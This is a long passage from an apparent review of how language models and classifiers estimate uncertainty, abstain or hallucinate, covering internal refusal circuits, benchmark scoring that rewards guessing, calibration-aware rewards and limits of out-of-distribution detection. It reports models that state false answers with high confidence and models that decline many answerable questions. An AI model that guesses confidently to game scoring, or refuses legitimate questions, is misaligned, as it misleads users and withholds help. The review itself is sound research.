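Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested whether semantic entropy could separate answerable from unanswerable questions. Its average AUROC across ten language models was about 0.53, barely better than chance. This is a harsh test because a model that responds to an unanswerable question with "nobody knows" ten times out of ten has a semantic entropy of zero, just like a model that answers "Paris" ten times. Semantic entropy is better suited to catching invented facts that differ from one attempt to the next.

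Dietterich points out that the scores usually used to compare such methods don't show how well a method would work in practice. He suggests reporting what share of questions a system must decline in order to reach 90%, 95% or 99% accuracy on the rest.

### Asking for a confidence figure

Users can ask a language model how sure it is. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues asked models whether a proposed answer was true, and used the probability assigned to "true" as the measure of confidence. Many researchers have since asked models to state their confidence in words or numbers instead, which is often the only option when developers don't release token probabilities.

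These stated figures tend to be too high. As an earlier section described, models can be about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether asking models about something other than confidence would work better. It gave 12 models 38 kinds of task, including coding, mathematics and moral questions. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, along with six other qualities, such as the effort the task took, its own ability and how pleasant the task was.

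For most models, another rating, usually effort or ability, predicted failure better than confidence did. The best rating's AUROC was on average 7 to 10 percentage points higher than that of confidence. Effort was most informative for tasks that required reasoning, while ability and confidence worked better for recalling facts. Ratings of pleasantness and other emotional qualities helped very little.

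The 7-to-10-point gain is probably somewhat inflated, because it compares confidence with whichever of the seven ratings was best for each model. Combining the ratings also helped, but only with a method that learned how much weight to give each one. The best such combination raised the AUROC by 5 to 17 points over confidence alone, depending on the type of model and the difficulty of the tasks. Averaging all seven lowered it by 7 to 12 points.

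Bhattacharyya and colleagues treat the effort ratings only as signals that may predict errors, and don't claim that a model can observe its own effort. A model might give a high rating because people describe similar tasks as hard, and the rating could still be useful. But a rating of 8 out of 10 doesn't mean an 80% chance of being right, so somebody has to check how often answers with that rating are correct before using it with Chow's rule.

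### Evidence inside the network

A model's written statements about its confidence may not reflect what led it to answer or decline. Researchers with access to the network can look for the parts that control this choice, change them, and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

In a study published in 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, broke down the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku into *features*, patterns that correspond to recognisable ideas. One set of features was active by default and led the model to say that it couldn't answer. Features that responded to familiar names suppressed this set. Michael Jordan's name activated them, so the model answered "basketball" when asked which sport he plays, but it declined to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person.

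When the researchers then artificially activated the features for known answers during the question about Batkin, the model answered that Batkin played chess. This suggests that some hallucinations arise when a name is familiar enough to switch off the default refusal, even though the model hasn't learned the particular fact. The mechanism therefore seems to respond to whether a name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the model can answer correctly.

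Nguyen and colleagues studied a wider range of questions in September 2026. They used ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and three kinds of unanswerable question: questions with no definite answer, questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document missing. Just before each model produced its first token, they calculated

margin = highest logit for a token that begins an answer − highest logit for a token that begins a refusal.

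A positive margin means the model is about to answer. The sign of the margin matched what the model did next 97.6% of the time.

The team then looked for the components that determine the margin. It gave each component an adjustable gate, from 0 (fully off) to 1 (fully on), and left the rest of the network unchanged. It tuned all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. It did this twice, once with a pressure pushing every gate towards 1 and once with a pressure pushing every gate towards 0. Gates on unimportant components followed the pressure. The components whose gates resisted it made up the *commit-abstain circuit*, which contained about 5% of all components in the median model.

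Those that favoured answering generally acted earlier in the network than those that favoured declining. Nguyen and colleagues tested both groups by amplifying their outputs by up to three times, with these results:

| Change inside the model | Unanswerable questions it answered | Answerable questions it declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Amplified components that favour answering | 41.8% | 21.0% |
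| Amplified components that favour declining | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Both changes worked as expected, but each reduced one kind of mistake while increasing the other. At much higher settings, amplifying the answering components tenfold almost eliminated refusals of answerable questions, but the model still answered many unanswerable questions even when the declining components were amplified a thousandfold. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a model can contain a signal that a question is unanswerable and still answer it, because the signal acts late and is too weak to reverse the earlier push towards answering.

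Removing components supported the explanation less clearly. Without the declining components, 17.1% of decisions switched from declining to answering and 7.8% switched the other way, which fits the explanation. Without the answering components, 31.7% of decisions switched to answering and only 3.4% to declining, the opposite of the expected effect. The margin also became much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions, so the answering components apparently carry much of the information about whether the model should answer, as well as pushing it towards an answer.

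The two studies describe the default differently. In Anthropic's experiment, the model declined to answer unless a familiar name suppressed the refusal. In the newer study, the push to answer built up first and the correction came later. Both accounts may be right, since the studies used different models and mostly different kinds of question.

Nguyen and colleagues also used the circuit to build a detector. They trained a small separate network to predict from the circuit's activity whether a question was answerable, and compared it with other ways of deciding. The figures are averages over the ten models:

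| Basis for the decision | AUROC | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The commit-abstain circuit | 0.86 | 81% |
| HaMI, a detector that reads the network's wider activity | 0.84 | 79% |
| The model's own margin | 0.78 | 69% |
| The same number of randomly chosen components | 0.76 | 69% |
| Agreement among several language models | 0.67 | 67% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.53 | 55% |

With the new detector, the models also declined 12.7% of answerable questions, down from 32.0%. The result for random components shows that the improvement didn't come merely from training an extra network. HaMI's result is almost as good, though, so a detector can do well without first locating the circuit.

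The detector learned to recognise unanswerable questions, which covers only one kind of guessing. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, such as a false birthday for a real person. The detector also trained on labelled questions, half of each collection, so it may partly have learned how unanswerable questions in those collections tend to look. On two collections it had not trained on, including tests with two larger models, its average advantage over the model's own decision was 7 percentage points instead of 12.

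## Why do language models guess when they could say they do not know?

A language model may guess even when it contains a signal that it should decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to incentives. Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" where its training text has gaps, but most tests score that reply no higher than a wrong answer. Developers who keep whichever version of a model scores best will therefore tend to keep one that guesses.

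### Why guessing pays

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, and abstaining earns none, so answering is the better choice whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that at least one answer always has a probability above zero, whatever the model's beliefs about the question. They assume that there are finitely many plausible answers and that at least one of them is right. The answers' probabilities of being right must then add up to at least one, so they can't all be zero.

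On a test that gives one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess at a stranger's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average. A model that guesses 1,000 such birthdays will get about three right and 997 wrong, and will still rank above an otherwise identical model that says "I don't know" 1,000 times.

Kalai and colleagues found a similar reversal between two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. Judged only by accuracy, o4-mini is the better model, even though it made more than three times as many errors.

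*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), the paper that introduced the SimpleQA test, counts unattempted questions separately from wrong answers. It describes the ideal model as one that gets as many questions right as it can without attempting those it is unsure about. But people often quote only the accuracy figure, which treats wrong answers and unattempted questions alike, although the test was not intended to be used this way.

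### Ten influential tests

To find out how common such scoring is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from four popular leaderboards (public rankings of models), mostly as they stood in June 2025. Nine of the ten use right-or-wrong grading.

| How the test grades a response | Tests | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | None |
| Multiple choice or comparison with a reference answer | BBH, Humanity's Last Exam | None |
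| Comparison with a reference answer | MATH (hardest level), Omni-MATH | None |
| Checks that a text follows instructions | IFEval | None |
| Running the code the model wrote | SWE-bench | None |
| Rating by a language model, from 1 to 10 | WildBench | Partial |

Even WildBench may favour guessing. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem, which probably includes "I don't know". A fair response with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

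Older tests also reward guessing over declining to answer. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, looked at four of them, including MMLU, which offers four options per question. A model that picks at random on MMLU scores about 25%, while one that declines every question scores zero.

Humanity's Last Exam also measures calibration, but Kalai and colleagues don't consider this a substitute for penalising errors. A model that answers every question wrongly and gives each answer 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Its user still receives only false answers, and may ignore the confidence scores.

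Ten tests are a small sample, and they include only what the leaderboards displayed. HELM, the collection behind one of the four leaderboards, contains hundreds of other tests, some of which reward "I don't know". For example, one question describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing the scene of a bombing, asks who probably planted the bomb, and gives credit for "I don't know".

### Stating the penalty

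The obvious remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, a model that is right with probability p expects

p − (1 − p) × L

from answering. This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the examiner therefore sets L = t/(1 − t). This is Chow's rule with the threshold turned into a test score.

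| Confidence needed (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

OpenAI's preprint of September 2025 misprints the second penalty as 2, which would make answering worthwhile from 67% confidence.

India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT have used penalties of this kind, and their instructions told candidates how the marking worked. Language models usually don't get this information. Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to each question, which they call an *open rubric*. They would do this in the established tests rather than in separate tests for hallucination, which few leaderboards include.

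Stating the scoring rule makes the comparison between models fairer. Without it, a model that often declines to answer does badly on a test with no penalty for wrong answers, and a model that usually guesses does badly on a test with a high penalty, even if both know equally much. A model that is told the rule can adjust how often it guesses. When Kalai and colleagues told the two OpenAI models that there was no penalty, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% of the SimpleQA questions. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, so its earlier low score had come from declining to answer and not from knowing less.

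Choosing the penalty for a wrong answer remains difficult. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes from a lecture by Kalai, gives the example of a wrong birthday, which may do no harm in casual conversation but could be dangerous in a hospital that uses the date to verify a patient's treatment. Users also rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering, so a model that follows stated penalties perfectly in a test may still misjudge how much a mistake matters in an ordinary question.

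### The SimpleQA experiment

Kalai and colleagues tested whether stated penalties would encourage developers to adopt a simple method that reduces hallucination. The model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether the answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains.

In February 2026, they gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without this consistency check. They ran the test first without stating how answers would be scored, then with the scoring rule in each question. The rules gave partial credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentives as a penalty for errors. The table shows points per 100 questions, with the score without the check first in each cell and the score with it second.

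| Model | Accuracy, scoring unstated | Right minus wrong, scoring unstated | Accuracy, told there is no penalty | Right minus wrong, penalty of 1 stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71, 61 | 43, 52 | 71, 73 | 46, 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49, 42 | 5, 28 | 50, 51 | 18, 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49, 36 | 2, 21 | 49, 51 | 22, 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37, 34 | 7, 14 | 46, 47 | 14, 17 |

The first two columns of scores also show how many answers were wrong. For GPT-5, the check cut wrong answers from about 44 to 14 per 100 questions, but right answers also fell by 7. Gemini's wrong answers fell from 28 to 9, Grok's from 47 to 15 and Claude's from 30 to 20. Most users would probably welcome these changes, but all four models score worse with the check when only accuracy is counted.

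When models were told the scoring, the check improved every model's score at every penalty the team tried. This supports open rubrics less than it seems to, because the check also helped when the examiner deducted points for wrong answers without telling the model. The penalty alone was enough to favour the check. When the stated penalty was zero, abstaining was pointless, so the team instead had the model pick the better of its two answers, and the gain of one or two points came from having a second try.

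Stating the penalty changed the models' behaviour. When the question mentioned a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 5 to 18 and Grok's from 2 to 22, even without the check. But the models adjusted too little, because they were badly overconfident about which of their answers were worth the risk. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

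The experiment shows which version of a model an examiner would prefer, but it doesn't test whether a model trained under such scoring would hallucinate less.

### What post-training does to confidence

Developers often use *reinforcement learning* in post-training. The model produces responses, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the kinds of response that received higher rewards. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, this training creates the same incentive to guess as a right-or-wrong test.

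Such a reward can also make a calibrated model overconfident. Suppose a base model gives the four options of a question accurate probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. It will be right 30% of the time if it picks answers at random in those proportions, and 40% of the time if it always picks the first option. The reward therefore pushes the probability of the first option towards 100%, though that option is still right only 40% of the time. Training to predict text doesn't have this effect, because its loss is lowest when the probabilities are accurate.

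An early example is GPT-4, from 2023. OpenAI's charts show that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after reinforcement learning. Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, points out that post-training also reduced hallucination, so the model did not become less truthful overall.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 models decline to answer when they should, using more than 35,000 questions without a definite answer, along with ordinary ones. In one example, a dog's owner asks how much prednisone to give when the vet has prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A response counted as an abstention if it refused, expressed doubt or pointed out the problem. Another language model judged the responses and was right on 88% of a sample that people had checked.

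Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Models trained to reason step by step did worse. Two of them abstained 24% less, on average, than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science questions, where the extra training had improved their accuracy. Letting the models reason for longer generally made them more accurate but no more likely to abstain, and sometimes less likely. Their reasoning often expressed doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally distinguish unsolvable problems from solvable ones but fail to abstain.

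Both reasoning models learned largely by imitating solutions from other models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a right-or-wrong reward. Tülu 3 allows a better test because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of post-training. In the first stage, the model learned to imitate example responses, and in the second, it learned which of two responses people or other judges prefer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that these two stages mostly improved abstention, but the third, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, made it worse. The main exception was questions with a missing detail, like the one about the dog. Abstention on these dropped sharply in the first stage, perhaps because the examples included few such questions.

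The tendency to answer can spread to tasks outside the training. Ravikumar describes a 2026 experiment in which Yin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on school mathematics problems. The models became more likely to call software tools that were not available, although the training had involved no tools. Instructions in the prompt helped only a little, and further training to stop the behaviour made the models less useful.

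More recent tests still find models that answer when they shouldn't. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about concepts that don't exist, so any information they give about those concepts is invented. The six widely used models in its main test all struggled to abstain reliably. In further tests, larger models and reasoning models often abstained less than small general-purpose ones.

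### Rewarding honest confidence

If the reward causes the problem, a different reward should reduce it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence q, from 0 to 1, along with each answer. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward was

c − (q − c)².

The second term is the *Brier score*, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. A wrong answer scores −1 at full confidence and 0 at zero confidence.

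If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of q, the expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest when q = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Some other penalties would fail here. If the reward used the logarithmic loss, which has no upper limit, an answer with an honest 50% confidence would earn an average of 0.5 + ln 0.5, or −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0, so the model would learn to give false answers with 0% confidence.

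Damani and colleagues tried both rewards on a 7-billion-parameter model. They trained it on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two passages, after removing one or both passages from two thirds of the examples. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets. The errors below are expected calibration errors.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other tests: accuracy | Other tests: calibration error |
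|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 53% | 53.3% | 40% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37% | 53.9% | 46% |
| Reward with confidence | 62.1% | 3% | 56.2% | 21% |

The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward had a calibration error almost exactly equal to its error rate, both on HotpotQA and on the other tests, as we would expect from a model that reports nearly 100% confidence in everything. Its confidence also had an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. It reduced the error less on unfamiliar tests, where the average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy is still too large for a decision that depends on the exact confidence figure.

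Researchers have since tried to train models directly on stated confidence targets. This is difficult because the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at a target of 50% but 99 at a target of 99%, so a few mistakes at high targets can dominate the training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) attributes earlier failures partly to this unstable scale and partly to a loss of useful signals. It found that such training was feasible for models of several sizes when the rewards were more stable. *CalibraRL* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to models that must answer from supplied documents or say "I don't know", and measures confidence by the average probability of a response's tokens.

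A reward for abstaining must not make a model decline questions it could answer. In *Know2Guess*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine small and medium-sized models on 867 answerable questions and 213 with no supported answer, many about invented people or events.

| Model | Declined unanswerable questions | Declined answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.3% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 36.0% |
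| Qwen3.5-9B | 92.5% | 5.7% |

Qwen3-8B would score highest on a test of only unanswerable questions, but Qwen3.5-9B, a later model of about the same size, was much better at balancing when to answer and when to decline. Part of this success may come from superficial clues, because a simple program that looked only at words and letter sequences could distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.98. Rewording the instructions also changed one model's overall score by 16 percentage points.

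### Are benchmarks really to blame?

The least documented part of the incentive account is how public tests influence training. Kalai and colleagues say that developers effectively optimise test scores when they choose data, designs and training methods. They note that Google and OpenAI publish results on several of the ten tests. This shows that the companies care about the scores, but not how much the scores influence training. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini, so a lower headline score does not always prevent the release of a more cautious model.

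Ravikumar separates three influences on whether a model guesses: the reward during training, the choice of models by leaderboard score, and a company's decisions about its product. A public test directly affects the training reward only if developers also train on that test. The Tülu 3 experiments and those by Damani and colleagues concern the training reward, and they give fairly strong evidence that right-or-wrong scoring encourages guessing. The case that leaderboards encourage it rests mostly on an argument about what a rational developer would do. Developers choose their own training rewards, so they can change them without waiting for leaderboards to change.

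Models might instead learn to guess from human preferences, since many developers train them on people's choices between responses, and people may prefer a confident answer to an honest "I don't know". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that such training rewards plausible made-up answers, but offers no experiment that isolates the effect. This is credible because people in the study by Kim and colleagues were less willing to reuse a system that hedged. But preference training mostly improved abstention in Tülu 3, and Kirichenko and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this in Llama 3.1, whose post-training included repeated rounds of preference training. In the models whose training stages we can compare, preference training harmed abstention less than the right-or-wrong reward did. Human preferences may still make commercial chatbots too confident, because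 companies have their own data and want users to return.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the incentive account. It argues that a language model can't detect when an answer lacks support, so rewarding abstention can only teach it to say "I don't know" in contexts that resemble its training examples. This is a fair warning about unfamiliar questions, as the clues in *Know2Guess* illustrate, but the claim that a model can't determine when to abstain is too strong. The detector by Nguyen and colleagues usually made the right decision from a model's internal activity. Even on unfamiliar tests, Damani and colleagues' model ranked right answers above wrong ones by confidence 68% of the time. A suitable reward can make use of these signals, though they are imperfect.

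Kalai and colleagues report that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, and Ravikumar credits training for honesty with narrowing the gap. This fits the view that incentives affect guessing, but it counts against the idea that little can improve until the main leaderboards change. Incentives are also not the only cause of the fall, since the leading model gave fewer wrong answers on AA-Omniscience mainly because its knowledge had improved. To test the incentive account properly, a developer would need to train two large models that differ only in whether errors are penalized, and compare how often they guess.

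### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's written rules already discourage guessing. The December 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, ranked a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. In OpenAI's summary of the document, it is better for a model to express uncertainty or ask for clarification than to confidently give information that may be wrong. In October 2026, OpenAI revised the document to make honesty and transparency one of five central values, as it described in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

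Any penalty above zero ranks a wrong answer below an abstention, but this ranking doesn't specify how confident a model should be before it answers. A model that answers at 1% confidence and one that answers only at 99% could both be following it.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's tests, includes a "net score" that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Under this score, answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% confident. Kalai and colleagues consider that threshold better than the usual one of zero, but not suitable for every question. For example, a model that is 51% sure how many people a lift can safely carry should not simply state the number.

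## Does the warning work on inputs unlike the training data?

Even a model with the right incentives has to learn from examples which of its answers are doubtful, so any gaps in its training data affect this skill too. The strongest objection to uncertainty estimates is therefore that they can fail in the same cases as the predictions. A program that diagnoses eye diseases from scans will probably misdiagnose a disease that was missing from its training data, and nothing in its training taught it to assign low confidence to such scans.

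The warning can still work on an input that the model gets wrong. If the model was trained on photographs of retinas, a detector may reject a photograph of a cat even if its training data included no cats, because a cat looks nothing like a retina. A new disease that resembles a known one is harder to flag, and also more dangerous, because the doctor may not notice the mistake either.

### Why "none of the above" is not enough

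Developers can train a "none of the above" class on only some of the things it should cover. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a few examples would be enough by training a network to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "other". The network correctly put bottles and cans in "other", since they are similar to cups. It failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines, because its training examples of "other" didn't show how other animals differ from porcupines.

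A related method, *outlier exposure*, keeps the original classes but trains the model to spread its probability evenly over them when it gets a foreign example. Li and colleagues tried it on a network that classifies the small photographs in CIFAR-10. The network became better at detecting most kinds of foreign image, but not handwritten digits. Its accuracy on altered pictures of familiar objects also fell by more than 10%, because the training had made it less confident about a wide range of images.

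An "other" class can work if the foreign inputs have something in common and developers know roughly what to expect. A postal service could collect stained and torn envelopes, for example. Li and colleagues consider this unrealistic for self-driving cars, which keep encountering situations unlike the previous ones.

### Confidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a common type of network, the ReLU network, becomes more confident as inputs get further from its training data. A *ReLU* is a unit that passes on positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network of these units divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a straight-line function of the input.

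Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate, and these rates almost always differ between classes. The gap between the largest logit and the others therefore grows without limit, so the softmax confidence approaches 100%.

Suppose a model diagnoses a disease from one blood value. Every patient in the training set had a value between 0 and 10, and the logit for "diseased" exceeds the logit for "healthy" by (value − 5)/2. The model's confidence is 92% at a value of 10 and 99.9% at 20, although it was trained on no values above 10. At 100, it assigns "healthy" a probability of less than one in 10^20. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence at 20 to 98%, but the confidence still reaches 99.9% at 35.

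The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixels have a maximum brightness. Hein and colleagues therefore tested images experimentally. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 95% on new CIFAR-10 photographs, 80% on pictures of house numbers and 83% on random noise. Its confidence was lower on the unfamiliar images, but still much too high. When the team altered the noise to raise the network's confidence, the average reached 100%, though the images still looked like noise.

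Training the network to be unsure about such noise helped in some cases. Its average confidence on house numbers fell from 80% to 26%, with no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its average confidence on CIFAR-100, whose photographs are much more like the training images, was still 76%. The training also did not remove the problem the theorem describes. Multiplying random images by a large enough number still produced 99.9% confidence, though the typical multiplier needed rose from about 8 to 45.

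Not all models behave this way. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, an older design that compares each input with stored examples, give all classes nearly equal probability for inputs far from the training data.

### When detection cannot be learned

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when any detector trained only on familiar inputs can succeed. They call detection *learnable* if some method's error approaches the lowest achievable error as the training set grows, whichever of an allowed range of foreign inputs turns up. They proved that detection is not learnable if that range is unrestricted.

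A made-up example shows why. Suppose a clinic's training set contains only known diseases, and 10% of those scans show a pale spot. Later, half of all new scans come from patients with an unknown disease. There are two possibilities:

- The unknown disease never causes a pale spot. The best detector accepts scans with a spot.
- The unknown disease always causes one. Of every 100 scans, 50 with a spot are then foreign and only 5 are familiar, so the best detector rejects scans with a spot.

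The training set is the same in both cases, so any method produces the same detector, which must be wrong in one of them. More scans of known diseases would not help.

In this example, familiar and foreign scans can look alike. Fang and colleagues show that learning to detect foreign inputs can be impossible even when they never look like familiar ones. In that case, standard fully connected networks can learn to detect them only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that meeting it provides little reassurance.

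Detection is learnable in some cases, such as when foreign images clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that different situations need different detectors and that we shouldn't expect a universal one.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the earlier theory too pessimistic because detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish *uniform* learnability, where one number of examples must be enough in every allowed case, from a weaker, non-uniform kind, where the number can vary from case to case. Several negative results become positive under the weaker definition, but developers who don't know which case they are in may not know when they have enough data.

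### Who bears the loss when coverage falls

Conformal prediction has a guarantee, but only if new cases come from the same source as the calibration set. Suppose a clinic's lists of diagnoses contain the right one for 90% of patients. Then a fifth of its patients start to have a new type of disease, for which the lists are right only half the time. The overall coverage becomes

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%.

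All the extra failures occur among patients with the new type. Among 1,000 patients, the lists omit the correct diagnosis for 80 of the 800 familiar ones, as before, and for 100 of the 200 new ones. If only one patient in 20 had the new type, coverage would fall from 90% to 88%, and the clinic would need to check roughly 900 diagnoses to distinguish that drop from chance. Rudner and Toner warn that it is often impossible to detect when the assumption behind conformal prediction has failed.

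Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average over all patients. Patients would prefer a guarantee for people exactly like them, but *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier proofs that no useful method can provide one for every possible distribution.

A measurement such as weight can take infinitely many values, so the calibration set will almost never contain a patient identical to the new one. Without assumptions, we can't rule out that outcomes change abruptly at this patient's values. A range that allows for every such change must have infinite average length. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) repeats this conclusion in its review of the field.

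Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker guarantee: 95% coverage for every group that contains at least 10% of patients. A crude method is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the failures fall in one such group, they affect at most 0.5/10 = 5% of its members. For errors that follow a bell curve, this makes the ranges about 43% wider. To protect every group of 1% or more, the overall target must be 99.95%, which makes the ranges 78% wider. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better than this one for all distributions.

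The result changes if we protect only certain groups. For example, a hospital can calibrate separately for patients under 25. But it must choose the groups in advance and have enough past cases from each, which it can't do for a disease nobody has seen.

### Calibration under increasing shift

These theorems concern worst cases. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran an influential early test of what usually happens. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each, and measured the calibration of several methods on all 80 versions. The table gives the expected calibration error for the median version and for the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded.

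| Method | CIFAR-10: median | CIFAR-10: upper quartile | ImageNet: median | ImageNet: upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Calibration got worse for every method as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling helped, but a temperature chosen on clean photographs was too low for badly distorted ones. Calibration worsened least for the ensembles, and five networks provided most of the benefit of ten. Doubling the width of a single network didn't have the same effect, so the ensembles' advantage didn't come merely from size.

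When the team randomly replaced some of the inputs in advertisement-click data, the ensemble was no better calibrated than a single network, and temperature scaling made calibration slightly worse. In another test, models trained to identify ten classes of bacteria from DNA also received sequences from 60 unfamiliar classes. Ensembles did best in this test, but even when they were at least 90% confident, they were right less than 65% of the time.

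More data makes the networks in an ensemble more likely to agree, so Li and colleagues argue that their disagreement is the wrong measure of how unlike the training data an input is. With unlimited data of the kind they were trained on, the networks would agree completely, but inputs unlike that data would still exist. In an experiment with a simple Bayesian classifier, more training data made detecting such inputs harder.

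This argument works only if familiar data can eventually determine the whole model. But in Young's hidden-bit example, described earlier, data from place A never determine the labels at place B, so a learner that allows for both possibilities stays uncertain. Real ensembles usually cover far fewer possibilities. Aldomà and colleagues point out that disagreement measures conflict between the hypotheses in the ensemble and can't reveal that the right one is missing. In their mixture of CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers, disagreement was the worst of the measures they compared for deciding which answers to withhold, and the probability of the top answer worked better.

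### Ambiguous inputs and foreign inputs

Li and colleagues argue more broadly that most detectors measure the wrong thing. A detector should determine whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data, but a classifier's confidence reflects which of its labels fits best. A classifier can have low confidence on a photograph similar to its training data because the photograph shows both a cup and a table, and it can have very high confidence on a photograph unlike its training data.

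In a test of 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, detectors based on confidence and similar scores accepted, on average, more than 60% of foreign photographs when their thresholds were set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Familiar photographs with several objects were especially hard to distinguish from foreign ones, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

Other detectors use the features a network has learned to measure how far an input is from the training data. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then tested it on images of dogs. The distance measure separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance. The network's training had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats, so its internal representations of the two were almost the same.

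Models learn more features as they get larger, but slowly. For the largest model, trained on internet-scale data, Li and colleagues built an "oracle" detector that learned from both familiar and foreign images. Its AUROC was still below 0.95 on a difficult set of foreign images. They call the remaining error irreducible, which seems slightly too strong, since the oracle was a simple linear classifier and a more flexible one might do better. But ordinary detectors have no foreign images to learn from, and the best of them scored lower than the oracle.

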